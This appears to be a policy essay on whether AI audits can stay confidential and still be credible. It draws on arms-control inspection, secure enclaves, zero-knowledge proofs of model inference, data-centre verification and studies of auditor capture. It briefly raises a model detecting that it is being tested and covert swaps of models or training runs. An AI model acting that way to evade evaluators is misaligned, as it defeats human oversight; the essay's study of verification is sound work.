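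Most AI evaluators don't answer to a rival of the company they examine. METR's and Transluce's unredacted findings go to the developer or to a board committee that oversees it. CAISI is independent of the companies it tests, but it is part of a government that wants American AI to win. These evaluators may be honest and skilled, but no adversary can catch their mistakes. An audit that only the developer can read is like a country inspecting itself, and no serious arms control treaty relies on self-inspection.

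An AI company should be able to show an evaluator much more than a country could safely show an enemy. New START's inspectors worked for a country that might one day bomb the bases they visited, whereas METR isn't going to attack Anthropic or train a competing model, so Anthropic's main risks are leaks and theft. This advantage would disappear if the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's AI companies. In November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) described talks between those two countries and Russia, but they concerned AI in nuclear arsenals, not inspections of developers.

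It matters just as much whether inspectors can measure what they are inspecting. Inspectors from two hostile countries can count the warheads on a missile and agree on the number. The IAEA has to make harder judgements, but it measures uranium and plutonium and has a standard for how much could make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Nobody has a comparable measure for loss of control of AI, so experts from rival countries could read the same files and still disagree.

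A large computing cluster may be the nearest thing AI has to a warhead, since inspectors could count the chips and perhaps check what they had been used for. Data centres, like battleships, are too large to hide easily. But a data centre looks the same whether its chips are serving customers or training a dangerous model, and better training methods let a company do more with the same number of chips. The model weights, customer data and research secrets may also be on the same machines. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, AI looks more like biological weapons, where negotiators failed to agree on inspections, than like missiles.

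### What an AI regime would need

Arms control inspections support the case for confidential AI audits only if someone with a reason to doubt the developer sees the full findings. This could be a second evaluator chosen by a critic of the company, or another country's AI institute. Britain's institute could do this for American models, but only if the developers give it access. Rival developers have the strongest motive to find faults, but they would also gain the most from learning the company's secrets. A few of their experts could read the findings if they agreed not to work on competing models for a year or two.

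Both sides also need to trust whoever reads the findings. Coe and Vaynman point out that an outside inspector can in principle solve the secrecy problem by reporting only whether a country is complying. In practice, each side has to believe that the inspector would report a violation and could keep spies out. METR has criticised companies that let it in, which is some evidence that it would report a violation. However, its two security near-misses in 2026 raise concerns about whether it could keep spies out.

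Developers would have to make promises that inspectors can check. A developer could promise to declare every model above a certain size, limit how many people can copy the weights, and run particular tests before each release. Inspectors could confirm that it had kept these promises without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. But these might be the wrong promises. A developer could keep them all and still cause harm, just as a country could stay within a limit of 1,550 warheads and still start a nuclear war.

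Before anyone knows the results, the parties should also decide what to publish. New START already allowed publication of each side's total, so a government could not withhold the other side's total on the grounds that it was embarrassing. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets the company remove any non-public information after reading the draft. A better contract would list what the evaluator may always publish, what it may never publish, and what needs both sides' consent. This would leave the evaluator and developer far less to argue about after a bad result.

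Managed access could help when a developer won't share information directly. A developer that refused to show an unreleased model's training data, for example, would have to offer another way to answer the evaluator's question, such as letting the evaluator search the data on the developer's own computers. Current contracts let some evaluators report that a company refused a request, which resembles the last step of a challenge inspection, but they generally don't require the company to offer an alternative.

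A refusal would also need consequences. The United States and Russia could each answer a violation by building more weapons, and the IAEA's board can refer a country to the UN Security Council. These threats don't always work, as Iran shows, but they give governments a reason to comply. An AI developer that ends a voluntary audit loses some goodwill, and may not lose any if the contract keeps the audit's existence secret.

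## Proving a result without revealing what was tested

Under managed access, a country can keep a secret machine covered as long as it answers the inspectors' question some other way. Physicists and cryptographers have tried to go further by giving inspectors only the answer they need. They first tried this with nuclear warheads, and researchers have recently got related methods to work on large AI models.

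### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some of their warheads. Each needs to know that the other is dismantling real warheads, not dummies, but neither will reveal how its warheads work.

The traditional solution is an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation coming from the object, and a computer in a sealed box compares the measurement with what a real warhead should produce. The box then shows only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

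Both countries have to trust the information barrier. The warhead's owner fears that the inspectors may have hidden a memory chip in it, and the inspectors fear that the owner may have rigged it to show green. Each side wants to be the last to examine it before the test, but only one can be. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) warns that information barriers are at risk of both tampering and snooping. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by the same researchers, says that they also make inspection systems more complicated and harder to certify.

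Their alternative never records the secret measurement at all. It needs a reference warhead that both sides accept as real, such as one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. The inspectors then check whether other objects match it. With small numbers invented for illustration, a test at one detector position works like this:

1. The owner knows that 600 neutrons will pass through a real warhead and register at this position. The two sides have agreed on a total of 1,000, so the owner privately preloads two detectors with 400 counts each.
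2. The inspectors choose at random which detector to put behind the reference warhead and which to put behind the object they are testing.
3. A machine fires neutrons through both objects, and each detector adds the new counts to its 400.
4. The inspectors read the totals. A real warhead gives 400 + 600 = 1,000. A fake that lets only 500 neutrons through gives 900.

The inspectors already knew that a real warhead would give 1,000, so they learn nothing from seeing it. They don't know the preload was 400, so they can't work out the 600. The detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons create visible bubbles, so they need no electronics that someone could tamper with.

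The owner could cheat by preloading one detector with 500 counts to suit the fake. But if the inspectors put that detector behind the reference warhead, the totals will be 1,100 for the reference and 900 for the fake. The owner escapes detection half the time in one round, but only (1/2)⁵, or about 3% of the time, in all five rounds. Glaser (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

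Real counts also vary by chance. A total of 1,000 typically varies by about its square root, 32, so 900 would be suspicious but 990 would not. Using more neutrons makes smaller differences visible. Barak and colleagues simulated totals of up to 5,000, which vary by only about 1.4%. The owner also has to vary the preload randomly. If it were always 400, all the variation in the total would come from the 600 neutrons, and inspectors who saw enough totals could work out the secret number from how much the totals varied.

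The method protects only owners whose warheads match the reference. If an object differs, the totals reveal where, which could expose part of the design of a real warhead that had changed with age.

Researchers at Princeton later showed with real neutrons that they could compare objects without revealing sensitive information about them, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*. They used metal blocks instead of warheads, and no arms control treaty has adopted the method.

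### Running a test that neither side can read

In AI tests, the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions are both secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that, in the past, one side had to risk exposing its secret. Either the evaluator sent its questions to the developer and relied on a promise not to keep them, or the developer handed over its weights.

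A secure enclave offers another option, because it encrypts its own memory and shuts out all the other software on the machine, including the owner's. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run a test inside one:

1. The enclave starts up, and the chip signs a statement identifying the software it is running. Both sides compare this with a published version.
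2. The developer encrypts the model and the evaluator encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can open them.
3. The enclave computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number. The hashes commit the two sides to that exact model and that exact test without revealing either.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a score.
5. The chip signs a second statement that links the two hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

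These signed statements are called hardware attestation. If a developer later claimed the score for a different model, the hash would not match.

Schnabl and colleagues built a working version with Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. Generating 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models work with, cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on a normal GPU server, a difference of about 48 times. Using ordinary processors raised the cost by a factor of 21.7, and the enclave itself roughly doubled that.

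Speed matters more than money, since a short test adds little to the cost of a whole audit. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, so 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours, compared with 8 minutes on the GPU. An AI agent can use millions of tokens on one long task.

The model also had to be compressed to fit. It answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU. An evaluator who tested only a compressed model could miss a dangerous capability of the full model.

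Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which should remove much of this overhead. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried one in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. In place of their real secrets, the participants used GPT-2 (a public model from 2019) and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues reported in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest writing the test, reviewing it and getting both organisations to approve it.

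In the pilot, the evaluator could see the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues also warned that a large model running on many GPUs might leak secrets through the timing of signals between the GPUs.

In August 2026 OpenMined and Google announced that the nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute had each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a GPU enclave. AVERI used unreleased questions from MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks, and the Singapore institute used its own. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the model's replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

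This was an advance on the 2024 pilot, although Flash-Lite is a small model and was more than a year old by then. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data.

### Trusting the chip

An enclave has the same basic weakness as the sealed box in a warhead inspection. Both sides have to trust whoever made the chip, and researchers have repeatedly broken into enclaves. The signature shows which software the chip loaded, but it provides little assurance if someone has stolen the signing key or found a way to read the memory.

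Google's pilot ran on Google's own cloud. The evaluators were protected against Google's software, but Google had physical control of the machines. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the software company noze, notes that the protections Nvidia declares for its H100 GPU do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. There is no sign that Google attempted one, and it would have had little reason to do so just for some benchmark questions. But a government testing for nuclear knowledge, or a rival country checking compliance with a treaty, would probably insist on machines in a neutral building.

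Running the same test on chips from several companies would make a forged result much less likely, because a forger would have to break every chip. But as Schnabl and colleagues point out, it would also make theft of the model's weights more likely, because a thief would have to break only one. Suppose each of two chips has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw. There is a 0.25% chance that both are flawed and a 9.75% chance that at least one is. So an evaluator who is mainly worried about a false score should prefer two chips, while a developer mainly concerned with protecting its weights should prefer one.

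### Mathematical proofs about a model's answers

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. The developer proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, and the proof reveals nothing about the model's weights.

Running a model involves billions of multiplications and additions. The developer encodes the whole calculation so that a single wrong step would cause errors throughout the encoding. If any step is wrong, a checker who looks at only a few random places will almost certainly find an error. As in the warhead test, this works because a cheater can't predict where the checker will look.

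ZKAudit, a 2024 system, used such proofs to let developers answer questions about a model and its training data, such as whether the data included a copyrighted image, without revealing the weights or data. It worked on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, not large language models. For language models, the best methods were still thousands of times slower than running the model normally, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026).

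Speeds have improved enormously since then:

| System | Model | Speed of proof | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method in a 2025 paper | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 150 seconds per token | One processor core |
| Earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion parameters | About 51 seconds per token | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second | One H100; outsiders could not rerun the test when noze checked |
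| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens per second | One H100; public code |

Most of these figures are hard to compare because the models and machines differ. But two rows are for the same model, and on that model FlashProve was more than 5,000 times as fast as the earlier proof, though the hardware may have differed.

Anthropic built FlashProve with university researchers and the cryptography company StarkWare, and announced it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), this takes about 39 minutes per model and covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can check it in 17 seconds.

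Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reported that producing a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. No company would spend that much GPU time on every answer, but a checker could ask for proofs of a random sample instead, because FlashProve can prove an answer after the model has given it.

Suppose a developer secretly used a different model for 1% of requests, and a checker demanded proofs for 300 past requests. The chance of catching at least one substitution would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If each request were 1,024 tokens long, one GPU could produce all 300 proofs in about 47 minutes. The checker's requests would have to look like ordinary customers', because a developer that recognised them could use the right model for them.

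FlashProve isn't ready for this yet. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, it handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the question. This is enough for a short answer but far too little for an agent's work. The researchers proved the main security guarantees in the proof-checking program Lean, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. In November, neither Anthropic nor any other lab planned to use FlashProve, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*.

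A proof can hide the model from the evaluator, but it can't hide the questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them to produce the proof. An enclave can hide both, but only from people who can't break it. An evaluator could use an enclave for the secret questions and then use proofs to check that the public is getting the same model.

### Checking what a data centre is doing

If two countries agreed to pause the training of new models, each would want to check the other's data centres without revealing the code and data in its own.

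The easier version of this task is inference-only verification, which checks that chips are only running approved models. Training verification would allow some training and check that it stayed within agreed limits, such as a maximum amount of computation. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) considers training verification harder to build but warns against betting almost everything on the inference-only kind.

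Both could rely on sampled recomputation. The data centre's operator declares what each chip has been doing and records its inputs and outputs. Inspectors pick a few records at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the work. The inspectors learn whether the results match but never see the model. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed something similar for training. Chips would occasionally save a copy of a model's weights, and inspectors would check that these copies fitted the developer's account of the training run.

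Proofs like FlashProve's could replace the trusted computer, but only for a small sample of a data centre's work. Proving all of it would require at least 70 extra chips for every chip serving customers.

Undeclared work is a bigger problem, because a chip could spend half its time serving customers, with perfect records, and the other half training a secret model. Inspectors would have to account for the missing time, perhaps by comparing the chip's power use with its declared work. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, because chips in a large training run exchange far more data than chips that serve customers.

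Lui's warning is worth taking seriously because even a data centre that only runs approved models could contribute to training. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to have a model attempt tasks, which looks like ordinary use. The operator could save these attempts and use them to train a better model elsewhere.

Some of the technology for this already exists. Certain AI chips can sign statements about their software, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which a server gets the key to decrypt a model only after proving that it is running approved software. Anthropic was exploring whether outside parties could hold such keys. But not all AI chips fully supported the necessary features, and the company still relied on its cloud providers for physical security.

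Many of the other parts, including separate devices that would monitor chips from outside, still have to be built or tested by people seriously trying to break them. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools aren't ready to use. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and watching them with satellites and inspectors. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits depend on similar tools, which is one reason they aren't yet possible.

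### What a valid proof leaves open

The warhead test and FlashProve both prove that two things are the same. If the reference warhead is a fake, an identical fake will pass. If an evaluator misses a danger in the model it tests, FlashProve can show that customers are getting that same model, but the model will still be dangerous.

A chip's signature on a score is valid even if the test was bad. For example, one score in Schnabl and colleagues' trial was the share of conversations in which the model gave a toxic reply, which gives almost no evidence about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The signature can't show whether the model detected that it was being tested.

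Enclaves could still make confidential tests more credible. Suppose CAISI wrote a classified test and asked several independent experts with clearances to review it. The experts could publish their verdict along with the test's hash. If a chip later signed a result that included the same hash, the public would know that the government had used the test the experts approved, without seeing the questions. People would still have to trust the experts' judgement.

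This works best for tests that evaluators can write in advance. In the 2024 pilot, both organisations had to approve the code before it ran. Investigators often can't plan that far ahead. METR could have done some of its work on the Hugging Face attack in an enclave, but it would have needed approval for each new idea and a way to notice which transcripts it was missing.

A signed test result also doesn't show that the public is using the model that the evaluator tested. Schnabl and colleagues' system and FlashProve can both close this gap by linking a public answer to a particular set of weights. The developer would have to use one of them on its live product and publish a new fingerprint whenever it changed the model. Even then, a model's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and filters as well as its weights. The developer could also keep a more dangerous model in-house and never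 publish a fingerprint for it.

No proof can establish that staff told the truth. A company could publish a hash of its safety records every week, which would make any later changes to them detectable. But if a manager falsely recorded that a team had followed the release policy, the hash would show only that the record hadn't changed since it was published. An evaluator would have to find the lie by talking to people and comparing their accounts with other evidence.

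A better demonstration would use a current frontier model at full size, running on many chips in a building that neither the developer nor the evaluator controls. The evaluator would run long agent tasks with secret instructions while a team of paid attackers tried to steal the weights, read the instructions and forge the score. A second evaluator would then demand proofs for a random sample of answers from the public product. To test data centre inspections, attackers could hide a training run among thousands of working chips, and inspectors who couldn't read the code would try to find it. The organisers would need to publish how often the inspectors succeeded and how often they accused an honest operator, because a country won't accept inspections that regularly produce false accusations.

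## Whether secrecy makes auditors less independent

A cryptographic proof can show that a test ran as described, but people still choose the test and decide what the result means. Their judgement may come to favour whoever pays them, gives them access or can dismiss them. This is usually called auditor capture. It doesn't require anyone to lie, since an auditor who always gives a company the benefit of the doubt may write much the same report as one who takes a bribe.

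Secrecy could make capture worse, because outsiders can't see when an audit is too lenient. But publishing audits would weaken some causes of capture much more than others.

### Six routes to capture

| Route | How it can soften an audit | What disclosure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The evaluator depends on the company's fees, or on free use of its models | Warn readers, though the evaluator would still need the money |
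| Choice of auditor | The company picks an evaluator it expects to be lenient | Let other experts spot weak work, if they can see the evidence |
| Future access | The company may not invite a critical evaluator back | Make it embarrassing to drop a critic, if the evaluator can say what happened |
| Movement of staff | An evaluator used to work for the company or hopes to | Reveal past jobs, but not private hopes |
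| Shared outlook | Evaluators and developers have similar training, friends and assumptions | Let people with other assumptions challenge the reasoning |
| Political control | A government dismisses officials or blocks findings it dislikes | Make a missing or altered report easier to notice |

An evaluator can refuse fees and still depend on a company's resources. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but five developers have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's website. Readers who know this can treat a favourable report more cautiously, but METR would still lose something valuable if a company withdrew its support.

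Credit ratings show that publishing a verdict doesn't remove this kind of conflict. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Both agencies' ratings were public, but they differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

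Publication should help most when a company can choose its own auditor, because experts who see the evidence can expose a lenient auditor. Its effect on future access is harder to predict. Public criticism hurts the company more than private criticism, so the company has more reason not to invite the auditor back. A contract could reduce this pressure on the auditor by letting it announce that the company had ended its access, and when.

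Staff who move between a regulator and the firms it oversees can corrupt oversight even when secrecy rules are strict. In a scandal that became public in 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential information from people it had hired from the US audit regulator about which of its audits the regulator planned to inspect. McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues, in *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, found signs that clients left KPMG at a higher rate after the scandal came out, so publicity did hurt the firm, but only once somebody had exposed the leak.

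An outlook that auditors share with their clients may be the hardest problem to deal with, because the people who have it don't notice it. Some psychologists think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If they are right, better rules would achieve little, but an experiment in India gives reason to be more hopeful.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, many of the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a pollution audit every year. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

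The system's safeguards required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for a false report. But auditors and factories told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. Proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

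The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
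- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also made unannounced checks at some factories under the old system, which let the researchers compare the honesty of auditors in the two groups. These checks did not affect anyone's pay, and the regulator never saw the results.

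| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' soot and dust readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the colleges found that 59% did. The new system didn't end false reporting, since far more of the auditors' readings than the colleges' still fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

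Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at factories under the new system, so a change of auditors can't explain all of the improvement. Auditors who had been writing convenient reports wrote more honest ones when their incentives changed, which is evidence that involvement with clients doesn't make impartiality impossible.

Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories cut theirs the most, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories that submitted audits.

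Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

The experiment did not test publication, because in both groups the auditor's report went only to the factory and the regulator. The audits became much more honest while remaining confidential, which is good evidence that secrecy from the public doesn't have to corrupt auditors. But the auditors couldn't keep their work secret from everyone, because somebody with the same access and no reason to please the factory repeated one in five of their measurements. Most confidential AI audits have no such check.

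An AI version could work well for facts, such as the number of employees who can copy the model weights. It would work less well for judgements about loss of control, which a second evaluator could dispute but not measure. A more honest report might also have less effect if nobody could punish the developer for what it contained.

### Criticisms that stay private for a year

The United States has tested disclosure more directly on the auditors of public companies. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Part I of an inspection report covers audits in which the firm didn't gather enough evidence for its opinion, and is public immediately. Part II criticises the firm's quality controls, the systems meant to make all its audits reliable, and is private at first.

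The firm then has 12 months to deal with the criticisms in Part II. The board keeps them private if it is satisfied with the firm's response and otherwise publishes them, according to the PCAOB's *Remediation*. The chance to avoid public embarrassment gives the firm a reason to fix its problems.

The criticisms seem useful to companies choosing an auditor. *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms' Quality Control System Deficiencies* found that firms with more quality control problems, especially in how they performed audits, tended to do worse audits.

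Yet Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, found no evidence that clients reacted when the board published Part II. They compared changes in audit firms' market share, controlling for the previous year's changes. Firms whose audit work the board had criticised lost market share earlier, after Part I came out. Firms whose management it had criticised lost market share after the 12 months ended but before the criticisms became public, so clients seemed to know about them already. The finding casts doubt on earlier research that concluded clients learned something new from publication.

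Publication may have affected the audit firms. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) examined 158 published reports from 2004 to 2012. The number of problems in a report affected whether smaller firms gave up their registration with the PCAOB. This could mean that weak auditors left the market, but it doesn't show whether the firms that stayed improved.

Investors also appear to use the part of the report published immediately. In *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues studied audit firms with so few clients that a reader could almost tell which company an inspection concerned. The company's share price tended to rise after a clean inspection and fall after a bad one. *Market-Based Incentives for Optimal Audit Quality*, another version of the working paper, reports that delays made the inspections less informative.

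These studies measured market share, registrations and share prices, not whether publication made auditors more willing to stand up to a client, so they are only indirect evidence about capture. They suggest customers can learn about weak auditors privately, since an audit firm may tell its clients' boards about unpublished criticisms. The people a dangerous AI model might harm have no such arrangement with the evaluator, so they would learn much more from publication than an accounting firm's clients did.

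Delaying publication could still work for AI evaluators. An oversight body could privately tell an evaluator that its tests were weak, then publish the criticism if the evaluator didn't improve them. Twelve months would be too long, because a developer may replace its best model more than once in that time.

### How good relations shaped METR's pilot

METR has been unusually frank about its dependence on the companies it examines. In its pilot of February and March 2026, it wrote private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

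METR could release the public report without the companies' approval, though some earlier arrangements had required a company's approval before publication. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

Even so, METR wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Its work relies on good relationships with companies, and METR said this had influenced the design of the pilot, including the option to leave silently. It had also influenced smaller decisions:

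- METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

METR stood by its conclusions, and some of these choices are easy to defend, since a careful researcher would leave out a weak claim anyway. To judge whether METR left out claims because they were weak or to be polite to companies, readers would need to know whether it also left out equally weak claims that made a company look good.

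Avoiding comparisons between companies probably did more harm. The Gender Shades study named three competitors and showed which had the worst error rates, and all three released better products within months. If a report doesn't make clear which company has the weakest monitoring, each can assume it's another company.

The option to leave also gave the companies bargaining power. A company could leave at any point until it had approved some of its private information for publication, and during that time METR was deciding how hard to push for disclosure. If METR pushed too hard, the company could leave. That risk could affect METR's decisions even if the company never threatened to do so.

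A commenter on METR's summary thought that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This seems right for a voluntary audit, but that dependence hasn't stopped METR from publishing serious criticisms of Anthropic since then, and METR has also received deeper access there.

The pilot gives mixed evidence on whether secrecy makes auditors less independent. Publication caused some of the pressure on METR, because a company has little reason to fight over a redaction in a report that only it will read. METR could in principle be blunter in the private reports. But a company can ignore a blunt private report, and outsiders know about METR's compromises only because METR published them. An evaluator working in secret would still need future access, and the public would not know to read its conclusions with care.

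### Control by the White House

A government evaluator doesn't need a company's goodwill to pay its staff, but politicians can put pressure on it. The director of CAISI, the American government's testing centre, lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since.

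On October 12 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story.

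In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two former officials wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. Critics worried that the White House might change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money, according to the story on ABC News.

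The White House replied in a statement that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, his AI task force, and had asked his science advisers for a report on risks. It also promised continued American leadership "for the benefit of the American people". The statement did not explain who could change or block a CAISSI finding.

There is no public evidence that the White House has altered a CAISSI report. Critics have some reason for concern, though, because Lutnick's invitation came about two months before the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its reports. Press accounts named Cairncross among the officials who gave that order. National security could also explain these events, and CAISSI was never fully independent of the president, because the president appoints the head of the department it belongs to.

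The PCAOB shows how much publication can matter when people suspect political pressure. Since 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, has replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. In August 2026 the PCAOB published its latest inspections of the four largest audit firms. They found serious problems in 8% of the audits inspected, down from 20% a year earlier and 26% the year before that. At Ernst & Young the share had fallen from 28% to 5%.

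In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, asked whether the firms had improved or the regulator had become more lenient. He estimated a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation explained the overall fall in deficiencies. The firms can challenge a draft report before the public sees it. The PCAOB's new chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young, and Kramer asked whether they had stayed out of decisions about the firm.

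Kramer admits that the suspicion is speculative. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have chosen easier audits to check. The law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret, so the public can't tell which explanation is right. But Kramer could see that something had changed, because the PCAOB has to publish its results. If CAISI became much more lenient towards American models, outsiders would have no regular series of results that could show the change.

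Congress could require CAISI to publish a basic report on each major American model by a fixed date, with sensitive details removed. The White House could still put pressure on the staff, but a missing report would be harder to hide. CAISI could also record any change that outside officials requested, and an inspector general could check those records without making classified results public.

### Pressures that publicity brings

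Publicity can also distort an evaluator's judgement. An alarming report gets more attention than a reassuring one, and attention can bring donations, jobs and influence. A nonprofit that refuses money from developers may depend instead on donors who already believe AI is dangerous. An evaluator that reports only to a developer has less reason to impress the public.

The concern that evaluators will seek headlines is a fair objection to publishing conclusions without evidence. If an evaluator says only that a model is dangerous, readers can't tell whether it has exaggerated. If it also publishes the number of attempts and the results, other experts can dispute its conclusion. The risk is therefore highest when the conclusions are public and most of the evidence is private.

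Fear of lawsuits could push evaluators the other way. A study by the accounting researcher Nathan Lundstrom and two co-authors found that public inspection reports that identified deficiencies led to more lawsuits against the auditor. After a bankruptcy, for example, lawyers could take such a report as a sign of a stronger case. Lundstrom said in KU News' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) that auditors' dislike of lawsuits also gives them an important reason to do good work.

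AI evaluators might respond by testing more carefully, or by writing conclusions too vague for anyone to prove wrong. A small nonprofit might stop auditing, as some accounting firms did. There are only a handful of capable AI evaluators, so losing one would do more harm than losing a small accounting firm. Legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith would help, as long as it didn't also protect careless ones.

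Publicity can push auditors towards alarm if they hope for attention, or towards caution if they fear a lawsuit. Dependence on a developer nearly always biases them in the developer's favour. Hiring several evaluators with different funders could balance out some of the effects of publicity, but it would do little about the bias they share because they all need the same company's permission.

### A trial that could settle the question

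No study has randomly assigned AI audits to be confidential or public and then measured how honestly the auditors reported. The Gujarat trial provides most of the design for such a study. There are too few frontier developers for a large experiment, but it could use the many more companies that sell products built on AI models and make safety claims an evaluator could check.

Each company would agree to take part before learning which rules applied to it. The organisers would then make two random choices:

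- The evaluator's findings would either go only to the company or come out publicly after redaction.
- The company would either choose and pay its own evaluator, or accept one that the organisers had assigned and paid.

Everyone would know the rules before the audit began. Afterwards, a second team with the same access would check the same claims. The second team's results would not affect the evaluator's pay, and the evaluator would not know which claims the team planned to check.

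The main measure would be how often evaluators accepted a false claim. Suppose the rate was 29% in confidential audits, as in Gujarat's old system, and publication reduced it to 17%, a drop about half as large as Gujarat's. The trial would need roughly 200 claims under each disclosure rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if mistakes within the same audit were correlated, which they probably would be.

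The organisers should also count how often evaluators wrongly rejected true claims, because a rise after publication would support the worry that evaluators seek headlines. They would need to report how many companies withdrew after learning that their audit would be public, because the worst companies might leave, which would make publication look more effective than it was.

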